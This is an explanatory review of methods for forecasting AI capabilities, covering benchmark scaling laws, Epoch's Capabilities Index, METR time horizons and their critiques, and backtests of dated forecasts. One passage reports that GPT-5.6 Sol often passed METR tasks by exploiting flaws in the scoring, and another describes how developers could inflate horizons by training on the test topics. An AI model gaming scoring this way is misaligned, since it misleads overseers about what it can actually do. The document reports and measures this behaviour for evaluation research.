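Average scores across many tests are generally easier to predict than scores on single tests. Gadre and colleagues (2024) found a clearer trend when they combined dozens of benchmarks, even though individual tasks could be hard to predict. This is partly because averaging smooths out sudden jumps. If ten tests each jump from zero to full marks at ten different points, their average rises in ten modest steps. But a forecaster can't use that average to predict one particular dangerous or valuable ability.

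Lourie and colleagues classified the curve for each of the 46 tasks behind that result. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly, as the usual formulas assume. The other 28 included tasks where larger models did worse, where scores rose and then fell, where scores were very noisy or showed no trend, and where scores improved suddenly.

The 39% measures how often a simple formula fit the results, not how often a forecast failed. The formula had to be a straight line after a transformation of the loss, so an S-curve would probably fit some of the breakthrough tasks too. But only someone who already had results from beyond the jump could fit that curve.

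The classification was also less stable than it appears from the number. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second project that used several of the same training texts. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell irregularly in one project but followed a clean curve in the other. The projects set up the test differently, for instance with different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, the second project showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A missing trend may therefore be due more to the choice of models than to the task.

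Even with the same models and test scores, the text used to measure loss could change the conclusion. The researchers compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering test called CoQA. The RedPajama models appeared to improve faster when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared to be ahead when it was measured on a collection of computer code.

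### Tests on larger models and later training

As with forecasts of loss, the stricter test is to leave the larger models, or the later part of a training run, out of the fit and then check the forecast against them.

Krajewski and colleagues did this with 130 training experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters and twelve benchmarks. They compared the two-stage method with a formula that goes directly from computation to accuracy, an approach that *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also attributes to earlier work by Owen (2024). After adjusting for guessing, their formula is:

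−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

The equation has the same form as OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, and it produces an S-curve without having one built in. If each tenfold increase in computation halves the left-hand side, a model scoring 6% would rise to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with successive increases. The gains start small, grow, and then shrink as the score nears 100%.

The team fitted the formulas to smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. In the comparison between methods, the direct formula's average error was 2.0% of the true accuracy. The two-stage method's average error was 6.4% with an S-curve and 6.7% with a straight line. All three had fitted the smaller runs well, with average R² between 0.94 and 0.99. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which the second curve can enlarge.

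Across the twelve individual benchmarks, the direct formula's error varied more, from 0.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test.

The conditions of the experiment limit what can be concluded from it. A factor of 6.7 is little more than a year's growth in training computation at the recent rate of about fivefold a year, and far less than the factor of a thousand in OpenAI's forecast. The team used one training recipe and tested models before any post-training. It also left out results within five percentage points of guessing, because they were noisy and disturbed the fit. This is statistically sensible, but it excludes the range where a forecaster would look for the first sign of a new ability. Krajewski and colleagues note that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which varies by task.

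Hu and colleagues show how much of the error comes from the second curve alone, though their main aim was to build a better forecasting method. They trained a neural network to forecast test scores, using records from 144 earlier training runs. The models in those runs had 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and each was tested on 66 tasks as training went on. For a new run, the network was given the scores from the first 20% of training and predicted the rest.

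The researchers compared the neural network with ordinary S-curves that were given the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The S-curves were still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points, compared with 1.99 for the network. Even a perfect prediction of loss would therefore have left a sizeable error in the S-curves' forecasts. The network had a different advantage, because it was given the new run's early scores and the S-curves were not.

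For these tasks, a model's early scores predicted its later scores better than its loss did. A version of the network given the early scores but no information about loss achieved roughly 90% of the full network's improvement over the S-curves. Adding the loss on each separate token supplied the remaining 10%, but adding the average loss, which most forecasters use, gave no improvement.

A developer choosing between two training runs may care more about which run will end up ahead than about exact scores. The network picked the better run 76.6% of the time and the S-curves 63.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The network also gave a range for each forecast, intended to contain the true score 80% of the time, and the ranges did so 77.6% of the time.

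Hu and colleagues' method works only once a training run has started, and forecasting from 20% of a run to its end covers only a fivefold increase in computation. All 66 tasks have a fixed set of answers, so the results may not carry over to tasks where a model writes freely. But the network did well on a much larger model family, on a model with a different architecture, and on 13 tasks left out of its training.

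The small runs that forecasters start from may cause some of the difficulty. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. The outcome depended mainly on how thoroughly they had searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, they saw one but could not extrapolate it well. The extrapolation was accurate only with 256.

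Small models are more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Tuning every size equally lightly therefore makes the small models look worse than they should, which distorts the trend. The learning-rate schedule had distorted Kaplan and colleagues' results in a similar way. Better tuning should make the first curve more reliable, although the team warns that small errors still compound in extrapolation. To connect loss with ability, they rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities.

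### When the training data change

Developers rarely keep the data the same. They look for better text, add more code or mathematics, and often change the mixture partway through a run. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models only on C4, their formula still described general question-answering well, but the new models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics, which a forecast based on computation alone would not have predicted.

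The curve from loss to score also predicts less accurately when the model family changes. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the S-curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families as on new runs of familiar models.

Sun and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, tried to solve the problem by changing the text on which they measure loss. They grouped 16 benchmarks into six areas, such as knowledge, reasoning and code generation. A language model extracted the main concepts from the benchmark questions, a search tool found related passages on the web, and another model discarded the irrelevant ones. A language model then rewrote the rest as varied explanations, questions and solutions. This produced 86,102 texts, and the researchers used a model's loss on the texts for each area to measure its ability in that area.

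The simplest alternative, measuring loss on the benchmark questions with the correct answers filled in, predicted scores less accurately. On the knowledge benchmarks, the fitted curve typically missed the real scores by about 8.5 percentage points with the filled-in questions and 2.6 with the new texts (square roots of the reported mean squared errors). Text that resembles the benchmark questions apparently predicts ability less well than text that covers the same knowledge in many forms.

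Sun and colleagues also trained a model on two trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. The ordinary loss shifted abruptly at the switch, so the curve from the first half no longer matched the second. The loss on the new texts kept nearly the same relationship to the scores throughout, which is useful to a forecaster who wants to follow one curve across a change of data.

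The main results show how closely a curve fits a set of models, not how well it predicts others, so the work is not yet evidence about forecasting larger models. The method also starts from the benchmarks whose scores it is meant to explain, so it could miss whatever they miss. The tokenizer problem described earlier also affects losses from different model families, as the team acknowledges.

### When the methods improve

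Everything so far concerns what a given model will score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines what score is attainable with a given amount of pre-training computation, once many teams have done their best with post-training. The study uses about 5,000 existing results from public leaderboards and new tests of more than 2,000 further models.

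For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall on or below at each level of computation. For example, the curve for GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, puts the attainable score at 42% with 10^24 operations. They drew the curves slightly below the best results because leaderboards contain many outliers.

To test whether the line holds over time, the team split the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the line on one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. These four test broad knowledge, science and several kinds of reasoning. A later check covered 2,400 models missing from the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The best of them rarely scored above the old lines on these four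 benchmarks.

The stability is real but easy to overrate. Only 2% of models are supposed to score above the line, so a deviation of two percentage points can mean that twice as many do. A flat line that ignored computation was off by 3.6 points on average across the six benchmarks, against 2.2 for the S-curve, so knowing the computation helped only moderately. Zhang and colleagues also restricted the tests between periods to amounts of computation that both periods covered, so the tests show whether the relationship holds for the next few months but not whether it extends to larger models.

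Difficult mathematics was the main exception. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, new models kept scoring above the old line. The team estimated that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of its data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, the same estimate rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

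Leaked test questions could in principle produce such a rise. To look for leaks in a related case, the team checked whether models released after a 2025 mathematics competition did better on its problems than their scores on an older test would predict. The difference was not statistically significant, though a modest effect remains possible.

Post-training is a more likely explanation. On MMLU-Pro, models that had only been pre-trained already came close to the attainable score, while on mathematics they fell far short of it. Post-training therefore mattered much more for mathematics, and its methods were improving quickly. Someone who fitted a curve to pre-training compute at the start of the period would have expected a 13-billion-parameter model to fail almost every problem that the best models of that size later solved.

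## Combining many tests into one trend over time

A test on which small models already score 94% can measure little further progress. Harder tests also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

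The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it replaced Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43 problems. The errors may have lowered the first score, but they can't explain a rise of more than 90 points.

A forecaster learns little from either end of this series. A score of 5% on 50 problems means two or three correct answers, so one lucky solution changes it noticeably. At 97.6%, even a far better model could gain only 2.4 points. The test separated the best models well for about a year, so a trend over several years requires combining many tests.

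### One scale for models and tests

Averaging the raw scores doesn't work well, because developers rarely run every model on every test, and an average of saturated tests is itself saturated. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked instead for a common factor behind the scores. They collected results for about 100 public models rather than training their own, which is why they call the method observational. They arranged the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the few numbers per model that best reproduced the whole table.

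Very few numbers were enough to summarize a model's results across many tests, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Within a family of similarly trained models, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computation into ability. The team then used an S-curve to convert these numbers into a score on a harder task. This let them predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, using tools over many steps, from its results on simpler tests. GPT-4 already existed, so this was a forecast from one kind of test to another. Predicting the performance of a model that nobody has trained requires a further assumption about computation or time.

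Epoch's Capabilities Index makes the second kind of forecast possible by giving each model one number, which Epoch plots against release date. The formula comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer program searches for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores.

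Two hypothetical tests show how the scale extends beyond any single test. Both have a = 0.15, but one has a difficulty of 140 and the other 165.

| Model's ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 145 | 68% | 5% |
| 160 | 95% | 32% |
| 175 | 99.5% | 82% |

The two strongest models score almost the same on the easier test, and the two weakest score almost the same on the harder one. The models in the middle have usable scores on both, and the program uses these to calculate that the tests lie 25 points apart. It can then compare a model that took only the harder test with an older model that took only the easier one.

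The index therefore still works when any single test saturates, as long as someone keeps adding harder tests before all the old ones do. It is not strictly a fixed benchmark, because the tests that will place the models of 2028 on the scale may not exist yet and new results slightly shift old estimates. For example, Epoch gave OpenAI's o1 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in a later one.

### What an index point means

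Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to GPT-5, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. On any one test, gaining a given number of points multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, whatever its starting score. In the table, each step of 15 points multiplies the odds by about 9.5.

The scale has no true zero, so ratios between scores are meaningless, as with temperatures in degrees Celsius. GPT-6 Astra's 167 points don't make it 11% more capable than GPT-5. Equal gains in points also don't necessarily bring equal amounts of useful work or take equal effort to achieve. Choosing a different S-shaped formula would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, so a small bend in the trend could come from the choice of formula. The single number also hides differences between models, such as one being much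 better at mathematics and another at writing.

By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that growth had sped up by about 90% in April 2024, to about 15 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5 gives about 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual score. The extrapolation worked well over this short period on a known scale.

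The slope, however, depends on which models are plotted, as a dispute over Anthropic's own index of this kind shows. METR researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the estimate had been about 1.7 before METR added the unreleased models. With public models alone, he thought, one could still argue that the index jumped once, at Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, and otherwise rose at the same rate as before.

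On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) tried several versions of the graph and reported in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. The two readings are hard to tell apart over the past year, but they lead to different forecasts. The whole acceleration continues under the first reading, while under the second, part of it was a one-off gain.

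METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle the question from the published data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

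METR's time horizon measures AI ability by how long tasks take a skilled person, a unit that most people outside the field find easier to understand than an index point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it with tasks drawn mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These tasks take a skilled person anywhere from seconds to many hours.

People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits an S-curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time humans took. The model's 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which this curve crosses 50%. METR then plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic axis against their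 release dates and draws a straight line through them. The slope of the line gives the time it takes for the horizon to double.

The S-curve for one model can be written as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(H / t)

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and H is the 50% horizon. The slope s is how much the logarithm of the odds of success falls each time the task doubles in length.

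Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. At a success rate of 80%, the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.386. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the task has to be 2^2.31, or about 5, times shorter. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 2 hours. METR's original paper also found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

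Some models depart from this pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The first is almost 11 times the second, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4. The model's success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer, so it failed some short tasks and solved some long ones. Its 50% horizon set a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so a forecaster who followed the 80% trend would have seen little progress.

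The hours in a horizon measure how long a task takes a person. An AI model may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, or spend a day on it and fail. A ten-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in less than ten hours. Even on the test tasks, it would fail about one in five of those that take a person two hours.

### From horizons to a growth rate

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a second version of the measurement. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of its results and one later estimate, which Timothy B. Lee discusses in the newsletter article *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

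| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. With the new tasks, the figure for the whole period was similar, at about 196 days, or between six and seven months. For models since 2023 it was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks, and for models since 2024 it was 89 days. Part of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different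 spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a newer estimate of 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is between the two recent rates from January.

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in the forecast. If a 12-hour horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles 1.71 times in a year (12 months ÷ 7 months) and grows by a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3, to 39 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 3.33 times in a year and reaches 121 hours.

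| Doubling time | 12 hours becomes, after one year | In 40-hour working weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 39 hours | 1 |
| 131 days | 83 hours | 2 |
| 3.6 months | 121 hours | 3 |
| 89 days | 206 hours | 5 |

After two years, the trend lines with seven-month and 3.6-month doubling times differ by a factor of more than nine. The choice of start year therefore matters as much as any measurement METR makes.

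Researchers also dispute whether a straight line is the right shape. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and placed its turning point in the past, which means growth should already have begun to slow. They did this to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

Later measurements were evidence against the early turning point. A symmetric S-curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. The best horizon when the paper appeared was about six hours, so if such a curve described the horizon itself, a turning point in the past would have put the ceiling below about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the same month. That estimate is weak evidence by itself because its confidence interval starts at five hours, but METR then put Claude Mythos Preview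 at 16 hours or more, and the November update found no slowdown in the doubling time. The paper's more general warning still applies, since the later data ruled out only an early turning point.

Growth could also become faster than exponential. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument for this. A system that could do everything people can do, at any length, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth would never reach. METR adds that there is little data on how much faster growth would be, although some published timelines depend heavily on that number.

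### How firm the hours are

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. By 2026 it was running out of tasks hard enough for models to fail. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR without a firm upper limit on the model's horizon. METR calls the measurement "extremely noisy", and its researcher David Rein wrote that "we really mean it". The interval of 5 to 66 hours spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November rate. In May 2026 METR said that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had.

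METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that should take a person eight hours or more, and it estimated the lengths of the rest. Ajeya Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), gives this as one reason not to take the figure for Opus 4.6 literally, although she works at METR and the result had made her own forecast look too cautious.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty that METR's method leaves out, such as human attempts that failed and tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons rose by 28 to 47% when it accounted for failed human attempts. A systematic error in the human times as large as the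 typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Horizons are plotted on a logarithmic axis, so if every human time is half what it should be, every horizon is too, and the whole line moves down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, though. For example, ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people, which the available data can't rule out. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

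A further assumption is that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, so that difficulty plotted against the logarithm of human time is a straight line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, using item response theory and allowing the line to curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder for AI as they got longer. Outside that range, the line was close to straight. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

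The dates suggest that the flat stretch did not inflate the trend. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling in less than three and a half months. Even at the low end of Opus 4.6's interval, the later doubling time is under five months. Growth was faster in the range where Fithian finds each doubling harder, so the flat stretch can't explain the recent acceleration.

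Fithian calls this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. If the time a task takes humans were a poor predictor of its difficulty for AI, a horizon in hours would be a misleading description of a model, however precisely METR estimated it. Fithian proposes reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots that show how well human time and AI difficulty agree, especially as new collections include longer tasks.

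Cheating has produced the widest disagreement over a single model. Because a program scores each task, a model can sometimes pass without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this often enough that METR's June 2026 estimate ranged from about 11 hours when those runs counted as failures to over 270 hours when they counted as successes. An intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, equivalent to more than 16 months of growth at the November rate. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

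Both extremes are defensible for some purposes. A firm that wants working software would count a cheated run as a failure, but this may understate capability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task properly without it. More statistical analysis can't settle which approach to use, because the two measure different things.

Developers could also raise a model's horizon by training for the test. The HCAST tasks cover most of the range between one minute and 16 hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that published descriptions reveal their topics. Many of the important ones are cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and a company can buy or generate training examples of both. This does not show that any company has trained on such examples to raise its score, and the training may also produce real skill. But it would make the horizon rise faster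 than ability in software work generally.

### Which work the tasks resemble

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin rejects the chart more thoroughly. He objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. If those people were unusually fast or slow, the hours on the chart are wrong for everyone else. The reanalysis suggests that such a bias would mostly shift the horizons and leave the doubling time unchanged, unless the bias differed between short and long tasks.

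Witkin also objects that the tasks don't resemble real work, drawing largely on METR's own list of differences. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement about what a good answer is. No task requires the model to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few require it to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR had rated its tasks for such "messiness", and no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this the headline result because the messier half is closer to real engineering.

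METR had itself reported that models performed worse on messy tasks. It had also repeated the analysis on subsets of tasks sorted by messiness and found similar results, with models improving at a similar rate on the messy ones. This addresses doubts about the trend, but it is less useful for working out what a model with a ten-hour horizon can do in an office. A commenter on Transformer's website replied that the chart clearly contains some information, and that the useful question is how far that information applies to other claims.

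The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the headline horizon requires only 50% success, when many users would need 99%. By the formula, the model with a 10-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a 90% horizon of about 47 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes. METR doesn't publish a chart for 99% because it would need hundreds of attempts at short tasks to measure such rare failures, and a single faulty task could ruin the result.

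METR responds with its 80% chart, where horizons are shorter but have grown at a similar rate. As long as the slope of the S-curve stays the same from model to model, a stricter standard delays each milestone by a fixed time. Moving from 50% to 80% takes 2.3 doublings in the example, or about eight months at the November rate. Moving from 50% to 99% takes 7.7 doublings, or a little over two years. The slope doesn't always stay the same, as Opus 4.5 shows, and if it flattens as horizons grow, the delays will be longer than these figures suggest.

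METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons in fields beyond software, using existing tests. In scientific questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, horizons ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Self-driving improved much more slowly, with horizons doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. A forecaster can therefore expect continued growth in many fields, but can't assume that one field's horizon or doubling time applies to another.

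All of these tests are still limited to tasks whose answers somebody can check. Very long tasks raise a further difficulty, because most projects that take a person months involve other people. In its note on limits, METR says a three-year horizon could mean either that a system can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job with no help. METR's tasks involved no exchanges with a human, so they can't distinguish the two. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses laboratories' records of their own work to argue that extrapolated horizons are far too long.

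### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

The November 2026 update addresses several of these complaints. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research and development, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones. On the tasks that a program can check, the exponential trend continued, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues also state in the update's full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The longer tasks restored some room at the top of the scale, but they make it even harder to time people, since few experts will spend weeks on a test.

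Models did worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. According to the article, METR researchers judged none of the designs useful, although METR's own wording is milder and allows for borderline cases. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

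Designing an evaluation is close to what METR's staff do every day. It requires choosing a worthwhile question and noticing how a test could mislead, and no program can check either. The article links the gap to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This training works best when a computer can verify the result immediately, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

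If this explanation is correct, the horizon measures progress where current training methods work best, and it will overstate progress elsewhere until developers find a way to reward good judgement. The evidence for a lasting gap is still limited. It comes from a single round of results on a small number of tasks, so it can't show whether models are catching up, and human graders may disagree with one another. Sayash Kapoor, who had earlier warned against extrapolating scaling curves, welcomed the more creative evaluations. He said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and that much more work is needed.

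METR has also tried to overcome the limits of pass-or-fail tasks by comparing costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI system and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The AI system is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% speed-up took a person about 16 hours and cost about $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates.

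Six AI models then tried to improve on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. A measure like this has no maximum score, so it should saturate much later than a set of pass-or-fail tasks. Its weak point is the human cost, which METR calls very uncertain because most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work, and nobody had recorded those hours.

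## How dated forecasts compared with what happened

Extending a trend over time gives a forecast with a date, and enough of those dates have passed to check several forecasts. Judging them takes care because a forecast can come close by luck, and a dozen can all miss for the same reason.

### How to check a dated forecast

A forecaster has to fix the number, the date and the exact test before the results arrive, and for AI agents the test includes the harness. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software. It solved about 33% of them. The same model reached 62.2% with the best public harness. A forecast of 50% would have been too high for the simple harness and too low for the best one, yet forecasters often don't specify which harness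 they mean.

Waiting for a forecast's date to arrive is slow, so researchers also run backtests. They fit a curve only to earlier models' scores and check how well it predicts later models' scores. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted their curves to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They did this for six benchmarks and six forecasting methods.

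Predicting the best models' scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting a model's general ability first, summarised from its scores on other tests, and then converting that into a score reduced the error to 8.2 points. Using Elo ratings as the middle step gave an error of 9.5 points. These ratings come from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The worst method used training computation to predict Elo and then Elo to predict the score, with an error of 19.7 points.

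That last result shows that a good fit to past data does not guarantee accurate forecasts. The straight line from computation to Elo had an R² above 0.91, like every other line in the study, yet the method that used it had the largest error on hidden models. A backtest is a better check than a fit but a weaker one than a real forecast, because researchers already know roughly how the hidden models performed when they choose which methods to try. Some of the test periods also lasted only two months, and the team warned that it had little evidence about longer ones.

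An error in percentage points means little until the forecaster compares it with a naive baseline, such as assuming that the best score won't change. A simple measure of skill is:

Skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A forecast has a skill of 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it does as well as the baseline, and less than 0 if it does worse.

Many forecasters also give an interval, such as a range meant to contain the outcome in about 80% of forecasts. Anyone can meet that target by giving very wide ranges. Pimpale and colleagues estimated when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They were candid about the uncertainty, but a range of almost eight years is of little use for planning.

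Counting successes and failures has a further problem. Models released within a few months of each other use similar techniques, chips and data, and several may descend from the same base model. If a new training method works better than expected, forecasts about all of them will be too low at once. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent forecasts a correlated group is worth:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

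Here n is the number of forecasts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent forecasts (10 / 5.5). Ten misses in the same direction may therefore be evidence of only one or two mistaken assumptions.

### Early benchmark forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted benchmark scores. One question was about MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by mid-2022. Google's Minerva, a model trained further on mathematical text, scored 50.3%. The forecasters hadn't expected a score that high until 2025.

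The forecasters missed by 37.6 points, and a forecast of no change would have missed by 43.4, so their skill was only 0.13. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, but by much less, expecting 57.1% when the best model scored 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected in making image-recognition systems resist deliberately altered pictures.

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified they predicted 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best available one. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they predicted 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench they predicted 0.73, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert.

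At the start of January 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, well within the method's usual error. Repeating the score of 62.2% from the start of 2025 would have been almost 19 points too low, so the forecast had a skill of about 0.67. This was a good result for a prediction made 11 months ahead, though the team had warned that the forecast might be too cautious because its method ignored the growing amount of computation models use when answering.

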